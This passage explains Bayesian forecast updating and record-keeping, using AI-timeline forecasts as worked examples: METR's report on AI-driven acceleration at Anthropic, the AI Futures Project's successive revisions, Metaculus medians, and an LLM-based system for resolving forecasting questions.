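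Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the event will happen within the year, the chance that it doesn't happen in the first six months is about 46%. If it won't, the first six months are certain to pass without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.46, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 16%.

This decline comes from the shrinking time before the deadline. If she instead asks every month about the *next* twelve months, her forecast stays at 30% as long as the hazard is constant and she knows what it is. If she is unsure of the hazard, that forecast should also fall as time passes without the event. In the earlier example, the event was equally likely to have a 60% yearly hazard or to be impossible. After one year without it, the chance that it is possible drops from 50% to 29%, and her forecast for the next year drops from 30% to 17%.

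Silence is much weaker evidence when nobody would have noticed the event. Suppose that, in the one-year example, there is only a 40% chance she would have heard by now if the event had happened in the first six months. Six months of silence then lowers her forecast from 30% to about 25%, because the event may have happened without her hearing of it. METR added no new tracker entries between May and September 2026, but that was probably better evidence about METR's workload than about whether AI had stalled. Gaps like this will be more common if AI abilities are "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues put it in the title of METR's November update.

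In their report on Anthropic, METR's researchers said they saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they would have found a bottleneck if there were one. They had good access, but they also said that their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and that they weren't confident in it. Readers have less information than METR did because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

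### Why future changes should average zero

A forecaster can expect her forecast to change, but she shouldn't expect it to move in a particular direction on average. If she believes it will be 40% next month, she has a reason to say 40% today.

In the one-year example, there is a 16.3% chance that the event happens in the first six months and the forecast goes to 100%, and an 83.7% chance that it doesn't and the forecast drops to 16.3%. The average is

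0.163 × 100% + 0.837 × 16.3% = 30%,

which is where she started. The forecast will probably fall, but the rare rise is large enough to balance the many small drops. So a long series of small drops does not by itself show that someone started too high.

thezvi's complaint that many people revised their forecasts too late relies on this principle. He asked people who made large updates what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Anyone who would have answered "that progress is speeding up" should have moved before 5 November. In thezvi's view, a major update in response to the report was probably wise but showed that the person's earlier estimate had been a mistake.

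A large update doesn't always mean the earlier forecast was bad. Someone who thought the report was equally likely to show a doubling or no change should move a long way on learning which it was, and her earlier forecast would have been fine. It is fair to criticize people who had ignored the companies' public statements about their own speed. The criticism would be stronger if they had moved in the same direction many times in a row, since updates should average zero and so sometimes go the other way.

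### A test for too much or too little movement

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. The *movement* of a forecast is the sum of its squared changes. Its *uncertainty* at any moment is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They proved that for someone who updates by Bayes' rule,

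expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

A 30% forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The uncertainty falls to zero when the question resolves, so the expected movement is 0.21. If the forecaster in the one-year example updates once, after six months, and then learns the outcome, her forecast can take three paths.

| What happens | Chance | Path of the forecast | Movement |
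|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the first six months | 16.3% | 30% → 100% | 0.49 |
| Event in the last six months | 13.7% | 30% → 16.3% → 100% | 0.72 |
| No event | 70% | 30% → 16.3% → 0% | 0.05 |

The average, weighted by the chances, is 0.21, as the theorem requires. But none of the three paths has a movement near 0.21, and the middle one has more than three times that, although she did nothing wrong in any of them. The test therefore can't show that a forecaster overreacted on a single question, only how she tends to update over many forecasts. If her average movement over 200 forecasts is far above the average fall in uncertainty, she is probably overreacting to news. If it is far below, she is probably moving too little.

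The forecasts also have to be about reasonably separate questions, because twenty forecasts of AI milestones that all jumped in response to METR's report are closer to one observation than to twenty.

A forecaster can pass the test without using evidence well. Suppose she gives 30% to many events, ignores all news until they resolve, and 30% of them happen. Her average movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which passes the test. But her later forecasts would have worse Brier scores than other people's, because theirs would have improved as news arrived while hers stayed the same.

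### How people and language models update

The best-known evidence on how good forecasters update comes from *Small Steps to Accuracy* by Pavel Atanasov, Jens Witkowski and colleagues (2020). They studied a four-year tournament in which people made more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. They measured how often each forecaster updated, how far she moved each time, and how often she confirmed her existing number. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less accurate ones tended to confirm their first judgement or make rare, large changes.

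People who updated in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Those who updated often also looked at more information and improved over time, so checking the news regularly is probably a better habit to copy than taking small steps. The researchers did find one causal link, in that training improved accuracy partly by making people's updates smaller.

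Bayes' rule produces frequent, small updates when evidence is frequent and weak, as geopolitical news mostly is. METR's report was a large piece of news about AI. A forecaster who thought its likelihood ratio was 3 but moved by only two points out of habit would have underreacted.

Language models have done worse in tests of updating. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a user over several rounds. After each round, the model learned which flight the user preferred, so it could work out how much the user cared about price or the number of stops. The language models improved much less over the rounds than an ideal Bayesian program did, and less than people did. Training the models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses helped, including on tasks they had not trained on.

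In *Martingale Score*, Zhonghao He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the changes in models' probabilities average zero. They compared the probabilities that models gave before and after reasoning about a question, including questions about future events. The starting probability helped to predict the change. Models that already leaned towards "yes" tended to move further that way. By the standard of the previous section's example, they should have started closer to where they ended up. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better. Anyone who uses a language model as a forecaster can run the same check by recording its probabilities before and after giving it each piece of evidence.

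### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report was hard to update on because the evidence was important, uncertain and mostly secret. The researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from the company's own use of AI. According to the passages thezvi quotes, they saw scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on computing power and algorithms, and they held about 15 interviews.

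The main measurement, a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of Anthropic's benchmark scores, had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a number it called very uncertain.

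METR gave several reasons why the true speed-up could be smaller. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look fast, according to Infobae. But the estimate could prove too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR's team also had some disagreements, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

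Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which the AI works independently, while Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics at the top end. He couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. He thinks Anthropic's index is the better one to watch, because coding skill would let AI speed up its own development. But a company can also improve its AI's coding skill by concentrating on it, without its research as a whole going any faster.

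METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, the staff's estimate of a twelvefold gain in productivity, partly because people had put little effort into answering the polls. In a May review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey and cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers are.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a rival explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures had clearly sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. If these models also explain the speed-up at Anthropic, that speed-up is weaker evidence about AI doing AI research. But METR's comparison period, March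 2024 to October 2025, already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so they would have to have sped up progress again after that period.

The redactions make all of this difficult to check. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but not how convincing it was.

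### How the AI Futures Project used the report

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, it added about 0.7, which brings the total to 1.7. The result is sensitive to the guess of 80%. If AI caused only half of the extra speed, the figure would be 1.45.

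Their computer model of AI progress, which they had used for new forecasts less than three months earlier, had hardly allowed for this. Even with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They could either build a new model or keep the old one and check which of its possible futures still fitted the facts.

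The group did the latter for its quickest estimate. It runs its model many times with different inputs, each run producing a different history of AI progress. Out of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The group discarded the runs that did not match the report and looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the rest. This is a crude form of Bayes' rule that gives no weight to runs that don't fit the evidence and leaves the weight of the others unchanged.

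Before the report, the Superhuman AI Researcher had a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In the runs that matched, the median date was February 2027, only about three months after the report. One reason is that by September 2026, AI in these runs was typically already as good as the median human researcher at choosing research projects.

The group then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which pushed the dates later. Runs that matched in November alone had usually been below 1.2 in May, so they were growing very fast, more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. One extra data point could noticeably delay the forecast date, which suggests that readers should not take "February 2027" too literally. The group didn't adopt that result as its own forecast, but combined it with simpler extrapolations to forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher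 will probably arrive in 2027.

Matching a single number also ignores its uncertainty. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and if AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.24. A gentler method weights each run by how probable METR's findings would be if that run were true. Runs with a speed-up of 1.4 would then keep some weight, and the dates would spread out.

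### A rare outcome or a wrong model

When something happens that a model gave a probability of under 4%, the model may have been right and the event just unlikely. Filtering the runs assumes this. But the model may also have been wrong, and then the few runs that match could be matching for the wrong reasons. In this example, METR's estimate might also be too high.

A forecaster can divide the surprise between these explanations with Bayes' rule. The numbers below are invented, except for the 4%.

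| Explanation | Probability before the report | Chance of a reading of 1.7 or more | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right, and this is a rare outcome | 75% | 4% | 0.030 | 30% |
| The model is wrong and makes fast speed-ups look too unlikely | 15% | 30% | 0.045 | 45% |
| METR's method gives readings that are too high | 10% | 25% | 0.025 | 25% |

Each value in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of the products, 0.100. She first thought the model was probably right, but now thinks the most likely explanation is that it is wrong.

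This changes her forecast. Suppose the filtered runs give an 80% chance of the milestone by the end of 2027. If the model is wrong, she has no good replacement yet and says 50%. If METR's figure is too high, she goes back to her old 20%. Her new probability is

0.30 × 80% + 0.45 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% ≈ 52%.

She still moves a long way from 20%, but a forecaster who trusted only the filtered runs would be at 80%. The difference comes entirely from the weight she gives to the test the model just failed.

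AI Futures tried changing both the inputs and the structure of its model to find out what had gone wrong, but called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. It would be odd to be very sure of dates from a model that had just predicted poorly for reasons its builders could not identify, so AI Futures sensibly used several other methods as well. Most of those methods still relied on data from Anthropic.

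### Those who moved less

Other people updated much less on the same report. thezvi made only minor updates, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made major ones. He was more surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Under Bayes' rule, people with different priors can move by different amounts on the same evidence. If two people agree that the report has a likelihood ratio of 5 for "AI is already greatly speeding up AI research", the one who gave that claim 80% beforehand goes to 95%, a move of 15 points, and the one who gave it 20% goes to 56%, a move of 36 points.

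Sceptics of an intelligence explosion moved less for a different reason. According to Mother Jones, one of them wrote that the report "is missing too much", which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was much more alarmed, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. People who disagree about a report can usually make progress by asking whether their starting probabilities or their likelihood ratios differ. If their starting probabilities differ, they should discuss their earlier evidence. If their ratios differ, they should discuss how METR could have reached the same findings if AI was not speeding up research much.

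The Redwood Research post, a third reference point, estimated that making Anthropic's staff four times as productive would speed up AI progress by about 1.75 times. That figure is very close to the one the AI Futures Project took from METR's report, so by the post's conversion, something like the imagined fourfold increase had happened within months. A reader who had accepted the post's reasoning in advance should have made a large update in November, to expecting an Automated Coder in a little over a year. If that reader did not update, they would need to explain what was wrong with METR's figure or with the conversion.

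### Planned updates for the 32-hour question

The forecaster's 60% already takes METR's November reports into account, so she shouldn't change it again when she reads another article about them. She writes down likelihood ratios for new evidence before it arrives. Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

| Evidence | Chance if the answer will be "yes" | Chance if it will be "no" | Ratio | New probability |
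|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company claims that its new model can do a week of human work | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 65% |
| METR reports 24 hours for a new model by the end of February | 30% | 15% | 2 | 75% |
| METR announces that its tasks can't measure horizons above 20 hours | 3% | 15% | 0.2 | 23% |

These rows aren't independent. If a company makes its claim about a model and METR then measures that model at 24 hours, she should use METR's result and mostly ignore the claim.

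She can use the probabilities she has already given to work out how far to move if no qualifying figure appears. She put 45% on one appearing by the end of March and 60% on one appearing by the end of June. If March ends without one, her probability for the end of June becomes (60 − 45) / (100 − 45), or about 27%.

But she should first check why there is no figure. Suppose her 55% for "nothing by the end of March" consists of 30 points for METR publishing new horizons that fall short and 25 points for METR publishing no new horizons. She assigns 5 of those 30 points, and 10 of those 25, to a qualifying figure still appearing by June.

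| Situation at the end of March | New probability |
|---|---|
| METR has published new horizons, all too short | 5 / 30, or 17% |
| METR has published no new horizons | 10 / 25, or 40% |
| She doesn't know which | 15 / 55, or 27% |

If METR has measured new models and they fell short, the lack of a qualifying result is evidence about AI as well as about METR, and she should drop to 17%. If METR has published nothing, a strong model may still be untested, and the main change is that less time remains.

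## Keeping a record of updates

In mid-2024 Eli Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2038 to 2035. When he later listed his old forecasts for the AI Futures Project, he had forgotten why he made the change, though he thought it was partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. The list also includes a 2018 median for Daniel Kokotajlo, reconstructed from the only surviving record, a 30% chance by 2040 that he entered on Metaculus. That might correspond to a median of about 2070. If professional forecasters forget their reasons within two years, others should expect to do so too.

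The remedy is a log, with one entry for each change:

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Date | The day the forecaster changed or reviewed the forecast |
| Old and new forecast | Both numbers, for the same target and deadline |
| Information date | The last day from which she used evidence |
| Evidence | What she learned, with a saved copy of the source |
| Effect | The direction and size of the change that each piece of evidence caused |
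| Cause | New evidence, a changed model or parameter, a changed definition or condition, or a corrected error |

Recording what she had expected also helps. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a researcher explains that two AI models had beaten his expectations at the end of 2025. He didn't treat this as much of an update by itself, because some models will always be large jumps. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, then beat his raised expectations. Without a record of his expectations, a reader would see only three good models and wonder why the third mattered most.

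### Four causes of change

| Cause | Example | What it means for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A new model does better than the forecaster expected | Anyone who had not allowed for this should consider moving too |
| Changed model or parameter | She decides that AI could replace programmers at a shorter task horizon than she had thought | Readers should move only if they agree with her |
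| Changed definition or condition | Her forecast now assumes that nobody slows AI down | Nobody needs to move, because the new number answers a different question |
| Corrected error | She finds a bug in her spreadsheet | Only people who relied on the old number need to move |

If a log doesn't separate the causes of each change, a move from 2030 to 2028 could reflect faster AI progress, an easier milestone, or a corrected formula. If evidence of faster progress moves a forecast a year earlier and a stricter definition moves it a year later, the date stays the same and the log shows neither change. Mixing the causes also makes tests of whether a forecaster overreacts to news unreliable, because a new definition can move the forecast without any news.

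Even a careful log can mix different causes of change in a single row. In *AGI Progress Journal*, the blogger akimakimov records METR's doubling times with the previous estimate, the updated one and the difference. The February 2026 update to the doubling time since 2024 compares METR's figure of 89 days with 100 days from the blogger's own curve, fitted only to the best model at each point. The difference is recorded as "+11 days", which looks like a slowdown. A note on method below the table explains where the figures came from, so a careful reader can work out that they aren't comparable.

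### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail, so its dates show how useful a log can be and how easily readers can misread one. In the table, AGI means AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly any kind of mental work. A Superhuman Coder, which is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, does the work of a company with 30 copies of every programmer, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast.

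| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder, Lifland | 2030 | – | – | – | – |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | – | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Automated Coder, Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
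| Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | – | – | – | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland | – | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |
| AGI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | 35–65% before 2028 |

(The table is not complete. The group also forecast AGI in August, for example. The April 2026 dates for AGI come from subtracting the year and a half by which the authors said they had moved, and the last column gives the range across all the authors.)

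Dates are comparable only along a row, and the headline milestone changed twice: from Superhuman Coder to Automated Coder in December 2025, and from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher in November 2026. Kokotajlo's date for AGI was "2028" in April 2025 and had moved about a year later by the following April. Comparing that "2028" with his "mid-2028" for the Automated Coder the following April would wrongly suggest that he hadn't changed his mind. Between August and November 2026, his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved about a year earlier, but his headline date seems to have stayed in 2027.

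The authors gave these causes for each revision:

| Revision | New evidence | Changed model or parameter | Changed definition or condition | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Task horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than expected | A new model, with slower growth in computing power and staff | Automated Coder replaces Superhuman Coder | An overlooked assumption and a bug in the old model |
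| April 2026 | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and results for three new AI models | A faster doubling time; for Kokotajlo, a lower required task horizon | – | – |
| August 2026 | A new check of *AI 2027* against events; early results on research taste | Two new methods, based on coding speed and revenue | The forecast assumes the fastest technically feasible progress | An approximation that was no longer accurate |
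| November 2026 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic | Several simple extrapolations, and a filtered version of the model | Superhuman AI Researcher becomes the headline; the condition becomes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" | – |

METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 counts as new evidence here because the definition of the Automated Coder doesn't depend on which tasks METR uses. For the 32-hour question, the same switch would have changed the question's definition.

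**December 2025.** The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the best example of separating causes by size. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the Superhuman Coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. The post divides these five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Years later | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 | New evidence |
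| Other estimates of parameters | 0.4 | Changed parameter |
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 | Corrected errors and a changed model |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 | Changed parameter |
| Experiments need computing power, not just staff | 1 | Changed model |

New evidence accounts for only about an eighth of the shift. The largest part comes from a change in how the model treats the help that early AI gives researchers. The old model's builders had unknowingly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. They also overestimated how much AI would help along the way, half because of a bug and half because of how they chose to interpolate between the present and the milestone.

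Readers who don't see such a breakdown will come up with their own explanation for the change. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) wrote that it was not merely a corrected miscalculation, and attributed it to physical limits such as power shortages, slow data-centre construction and chip supply. In the published breakdown, about two of the five years have something to do with computing power, and mistakes in the old model account for at least one.

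This five-year shift is also a change in the model's output, and the authors' own forecasts moved less. Lifland distrusted the old model, so his median was already 2030 when the model's output was December 2028. He also distrusted the new model, and adjusted its forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. A forecaster who uses a model should log its output and her adjustment separately, because either can change without the other.

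**April 2026.** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. It switched to METR's new test version, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% task horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

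The post does not say how much each change contributed. For Kokotajlo's lower requirement, a rough answer is possible if horizons double at a steady rate. Going from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At 5.5 months each that saves almost nine months, but at four months each it saves only a little over six. The size of a change therefore depends on whether the forecaster makes it before or after the others, and a log that divides up an update should say in which order she made the changes. (Kokotajlo's own model is more complicated, so these figures are only a guide.)

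Opus 4.6 also appears in three of the four reasons: as a new result, as support for the faster doubling time, and as the cause of the lower requirement. These reasons concern how good AI is, how fast it improves, and how good it has to be, so this isn't necessarily double counting. But if Opus 4.6 turned out to be less capable than it looked, all three would have to change. Readers can see this only because the update lists its reasons.

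**August 2026.** Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again, by about seven months, and Lifland's by about five. The AI Futures Project had added two methods, but it also announced that its forecasts now assumed the fastest technically feasible progress. That assumption alone would move the median earlier for any author who had previously allowed for slowdowns, but the post doesn't give the effect for each person. The best way to record such a change is to forecast under both the old and new conditions on the same day. If a forecaster says "March 2028 under the old condition, December 2027 under the new one", readers know that the new condition moves her date three months earlier, and they can compare the March date with her earlier forecasts.

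**November 2026.** Lifland and colleagues did something like this when they changed the headline milestone. They put Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher next to the new one so that readers can compare them. A statement quoted by thezvi gives Lifland's earlier median as about 2030. The reworded condition probably matters little, because "no substantial deliberate slowdown" differs from "as fast as technically feasible" only in allowing small delays.

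### When a crowd changes its date

While the AI Futures Project's dates were moving earlier in 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" was moving later.

| Copy of the question from | Median date | Distance from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

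From November 2025 to July 2026, the median moved nine months later, but eight months had passed, so the event stayed about two years away. This happens if forecasters think the event has the same chance of happening every month, about 3%, and don't revise that estimate as time passes. The median then moves a month later every month without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Between August and November 2025, the median moved seven months in only three, which the passage of time alone can't explain.

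Many other people's forecasts also moved later at that time. In a podcast episode recorded on 29 January, Wiblin (2026) tried to explain why expected timelines had shortened in early 2025 and then lengthened again. He considered changes of mood and confusion as well as research results. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), opinion was already moving back towards earlier dates by the time he published. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI did not move earlier with it. The question's odd set of tests may be the reason, or the forecasters may not have revisited their answers.

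A crowd's forecast history can't settle this, because it shows when the median moved and by how much, but not why. The same people may have changed their minds, or different people may have joined, and the comments explain only the views of those who wrote them. The July figure also predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's November report, so it can't show how the crowd reacted to either. The history does have an advantage over Lifland's list, because nobody can revise it from memory afterwards.

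### Review dates and triggers

In April the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to review its forecasts every quarter. The second-quarter review didn't come out until 16 August because the group had been busy with a new scenario, a post on regulation and changes to its model. A reader in July therefore couldn't tell whether "mid-2028" was still Kokotajlo's view or only his last published one. Writing "reviewed, no change" in the record takes a minute and removes this doubt.

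The November revision came five days after METR's report, without waiting for the next quarterly review. A forecaster needs to review her forecast both on fixed dates and after major events. If she looked only when something dramatic happened, she would miss slow changes such as the passing of time. Without the reviews after major events, her forecast may be badly out of date for weeks.

She should decide in advance what would trigger an extra review and how each trigger would change her forecast. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, that would be evidence for earlier dates, and if it doubled or less, for later ones. Revenue was already growing about fourfold a year, so the first trigger required only that the trend continue. That makes sense if he expected growth to slow, as he did for benchmark scores. He also wrote that a reliable trend in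 how much AI speeds up coding would make him at least redo his parameters, and in August the group based a method on such a trend.

But his list leaves out how far he would move and what he would do if revenue tripled. He also mentioned private information and said he expected his next update to be towards somewhat earlier dates. Because a forecaster should expect future changes to average zero, he should have moved in December instead of waiting until April.

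Vague triggers are little better than none. One reply in the online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a METR trend that is "very obviously going superexponential" as a reason for much earlier dates. In a superexponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the last, but people will disagree about when this is obvious. A usable trigger would be "three doublings in a row, each at least 10% faster than the one before", especially with a note such as "move the median six months earlier".

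### Silent edits and rolling deadlines

Each entry's old forecast should match the new forecast in the entry before it. If they don't match, somebody changed the number without recording it. The AI Futures Project's posts fail this check once. In December 2025, Lifland gave mid-2032 as his median for the Automated Coder, but the April post says he moved from early 2032. The difference might be due to rounding, a small revision in between or a mistake. It matters a little because in April he moved his median by two years if he started from mid-2032, but by about a year and a half if he started from early 2032.

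Labelled edits are much better than silent ones, but they can still lose information. A note in the December post describes a fix made on 8 January as "moving the new model's SC timelines back slightly" (SC is the Superhuman Coder). The note gives the date and the reason but not the old number, and some readers will take "back" to mean earlier.

A page can also show a new date when nobody has changed a forecast. The website for the group's model used to open with the results for Lifland's settings. After several newspapers mistook these for Kokotajlo's view, the group made Kokotajlo's settings the default. Someone tracking the date on the front page would have mistaken this switch for a revised forecast.

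Saved copies that can't be changed prevent most of these problems. The group's November post links to a saved version of Kokotajlo's forecast with the date, 16 August, in its address, so anyone can check what he believed before METR's report. It also helps to save copies of other people's pages, because they change. A March 2026 copy of the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts doesn't show that its January medians are out of date, while the current page begins with a note pointing to the April update. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) attaches an archived copy to every news item and lists the forecasts that the item bears on, but it doesn't give the direction. Some of its archive links also have no date, so readers can't be sure which version of the page they will see.

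A rolling deadline is a deadline that moves along with the calendar. Suppose a forecaster says in January 2027 that an event has a 70% chance of happening "within two years", and says the same in January 2028. Her words haven't changed, but the deadline has moved from January 2029 to January 2030. The log should therefore use calendar dates and keep a line for each deadline:

| Date of entry | By January 2029 | By January 2030 |
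|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 70% | 84% |
| January 2028 | 45% | 70% |

These figures assume a constant hazard rate. She can honestly repeat "70% within two years" if she still believes it, but she has to lower her forecast for the original deadline, and a log that records only the phrase would not show that change.

### Two entries for the 32-hour question

The forecaster reviews her 60% on the first day of each month, and within two days if METR publishes a new task horizon or announces a change to its test. Both of these entries are invented:

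| Field | Invented entry 1 | Invented entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 December 2026 | 14 December 2026 |
| Old and new forecast | 60% → 79% | 79% → 75% |
| Information date | 10 December | Still 10 December |
| Evidence | A company claims that its new model can do a week of human work; METR reports a task horizon of 24 hours for that model | None |
| Effect | Up 19 points: odds × 1.25 for the claim and × 2 for METR's figure | Down 4 points: removes the factor of 1.25 |
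| Cause | New evidence | Corrected error: the claim and METR's figure concern the same model, so the claim should hardly count |
| Saved copies | The company's announcement and METR's page | Entry 1 as she first wrote it |

She left 79% in the first entry instead of replacing it with 75%. This makes the log less neat, but after a year of entries it will let her find out how often she counts the same news twice. Someone reading only the forecasts might mistake the drop on 14 December for bad news about AI, when it came only from checking her work.

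## Resolving and scoring the forecast

On 1 July 2027, someone has to check METR's website, apply the twelve rules of the 32-hour question and announce an answer. It hardly matters who does this if the rules fit what happened, but otherwise the answer depends on that person's judgement, which forecasters have to predict.

### Who decides

| Resolver | Works best for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Large numbers of ordinary questions | Staff time, and staff may not know the subject |
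| Named arbiter | Private bets, and questions that need judgement | Forecasters have to predict one person's opinion, and that person may have a stake or become unavailable |
| Expert council | Questions about AI that no published figure answers | Experts have little time and may disagree |
| Program | Hundreds of questions with answers on public web pages | It misses faults that a careful person would notice |

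In 2021, two bettors turned to an arbiter because the wording of their bet on cultured meat didn't settle the outcome. One possible test case was the kitchen of a company called SuperMeat, which at first gave its cultured meat away. Gil lists the questions this raised, such as whether a restaurant "sells" a dish it gives away. It was also unclear whether "regularly" meant during the months just before the deadline or any earlier period.

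Some questions name an arbiter from the start. One question in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question needs no definition of AGI, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as AI progress.

An arbiter's discretion causes forecasters little trouble if they can predict how he will use it and don't suspect that he has bet on the outcome. An arbiter should therefore have no stake in the answer and should publish his reasons. Finding flaws in the resolution criteria early causes even less trouble. According to Gil, the betting site Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who spotted one.

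A council of experts can answer questions that no single test settles. For example, it could judge whether today's best model *would* pass Metaculus' "weakly general AI" tests if someone ran them all, so forecasters wouldn't have to guess whether anyone will. But forecasters would then have to predict the experts' opinions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists do for its question on AGI.

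### Letting a program do it

Researchers at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested how much of this work language models can do. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. It worked in five steps:

1. The researchers supplied 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, as starting points.
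2. An AI agent with web search proposed up to seven rough questions for each text, 14,073 in all.
3. Another agent added precise resolution criteria.
4. Further agents rated each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether a program could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three went through.
5. The system removed duplicates, which left about 11% of the questions.

Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question by looking up the answer separately. For the 131 questions on which they disagreed, the system added a fourth agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, as a tiebreaker.

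An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and annulled three. The program had annulled only one of those three and had given wrong answers to two other questions, making four errors in total. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the program resolved about 95% correctly. (Their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimates are slightly below the raw 97% and 96%.) With only 100 checks, the program's error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

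The 96% is the share of questions the expert didn't have to annul. That is a lenient standard for a sound question, because a flaw in the wording may never affect how the question resolves. When outside forecasters read 149 of the questions, they called 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues also compare their annulment rate of about 4% with roughly 8% at Metaculus. But their questions covered about three months at most, while some on Metaculus run for decades, which leaves far more time for something to go wrong.

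The program's main weakness was that it almost never annulled a question. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. They also struggled to confirm that something had not happened. A search may find no report of an obscure US sanction even if one was imposed. The 32-hour question has the same difficulty, since a "no" requires that no post or data file on METR's site contains a qualifying figure. None of the twelve topics in the question set was AI, so the 95% may not hold for AI questions.

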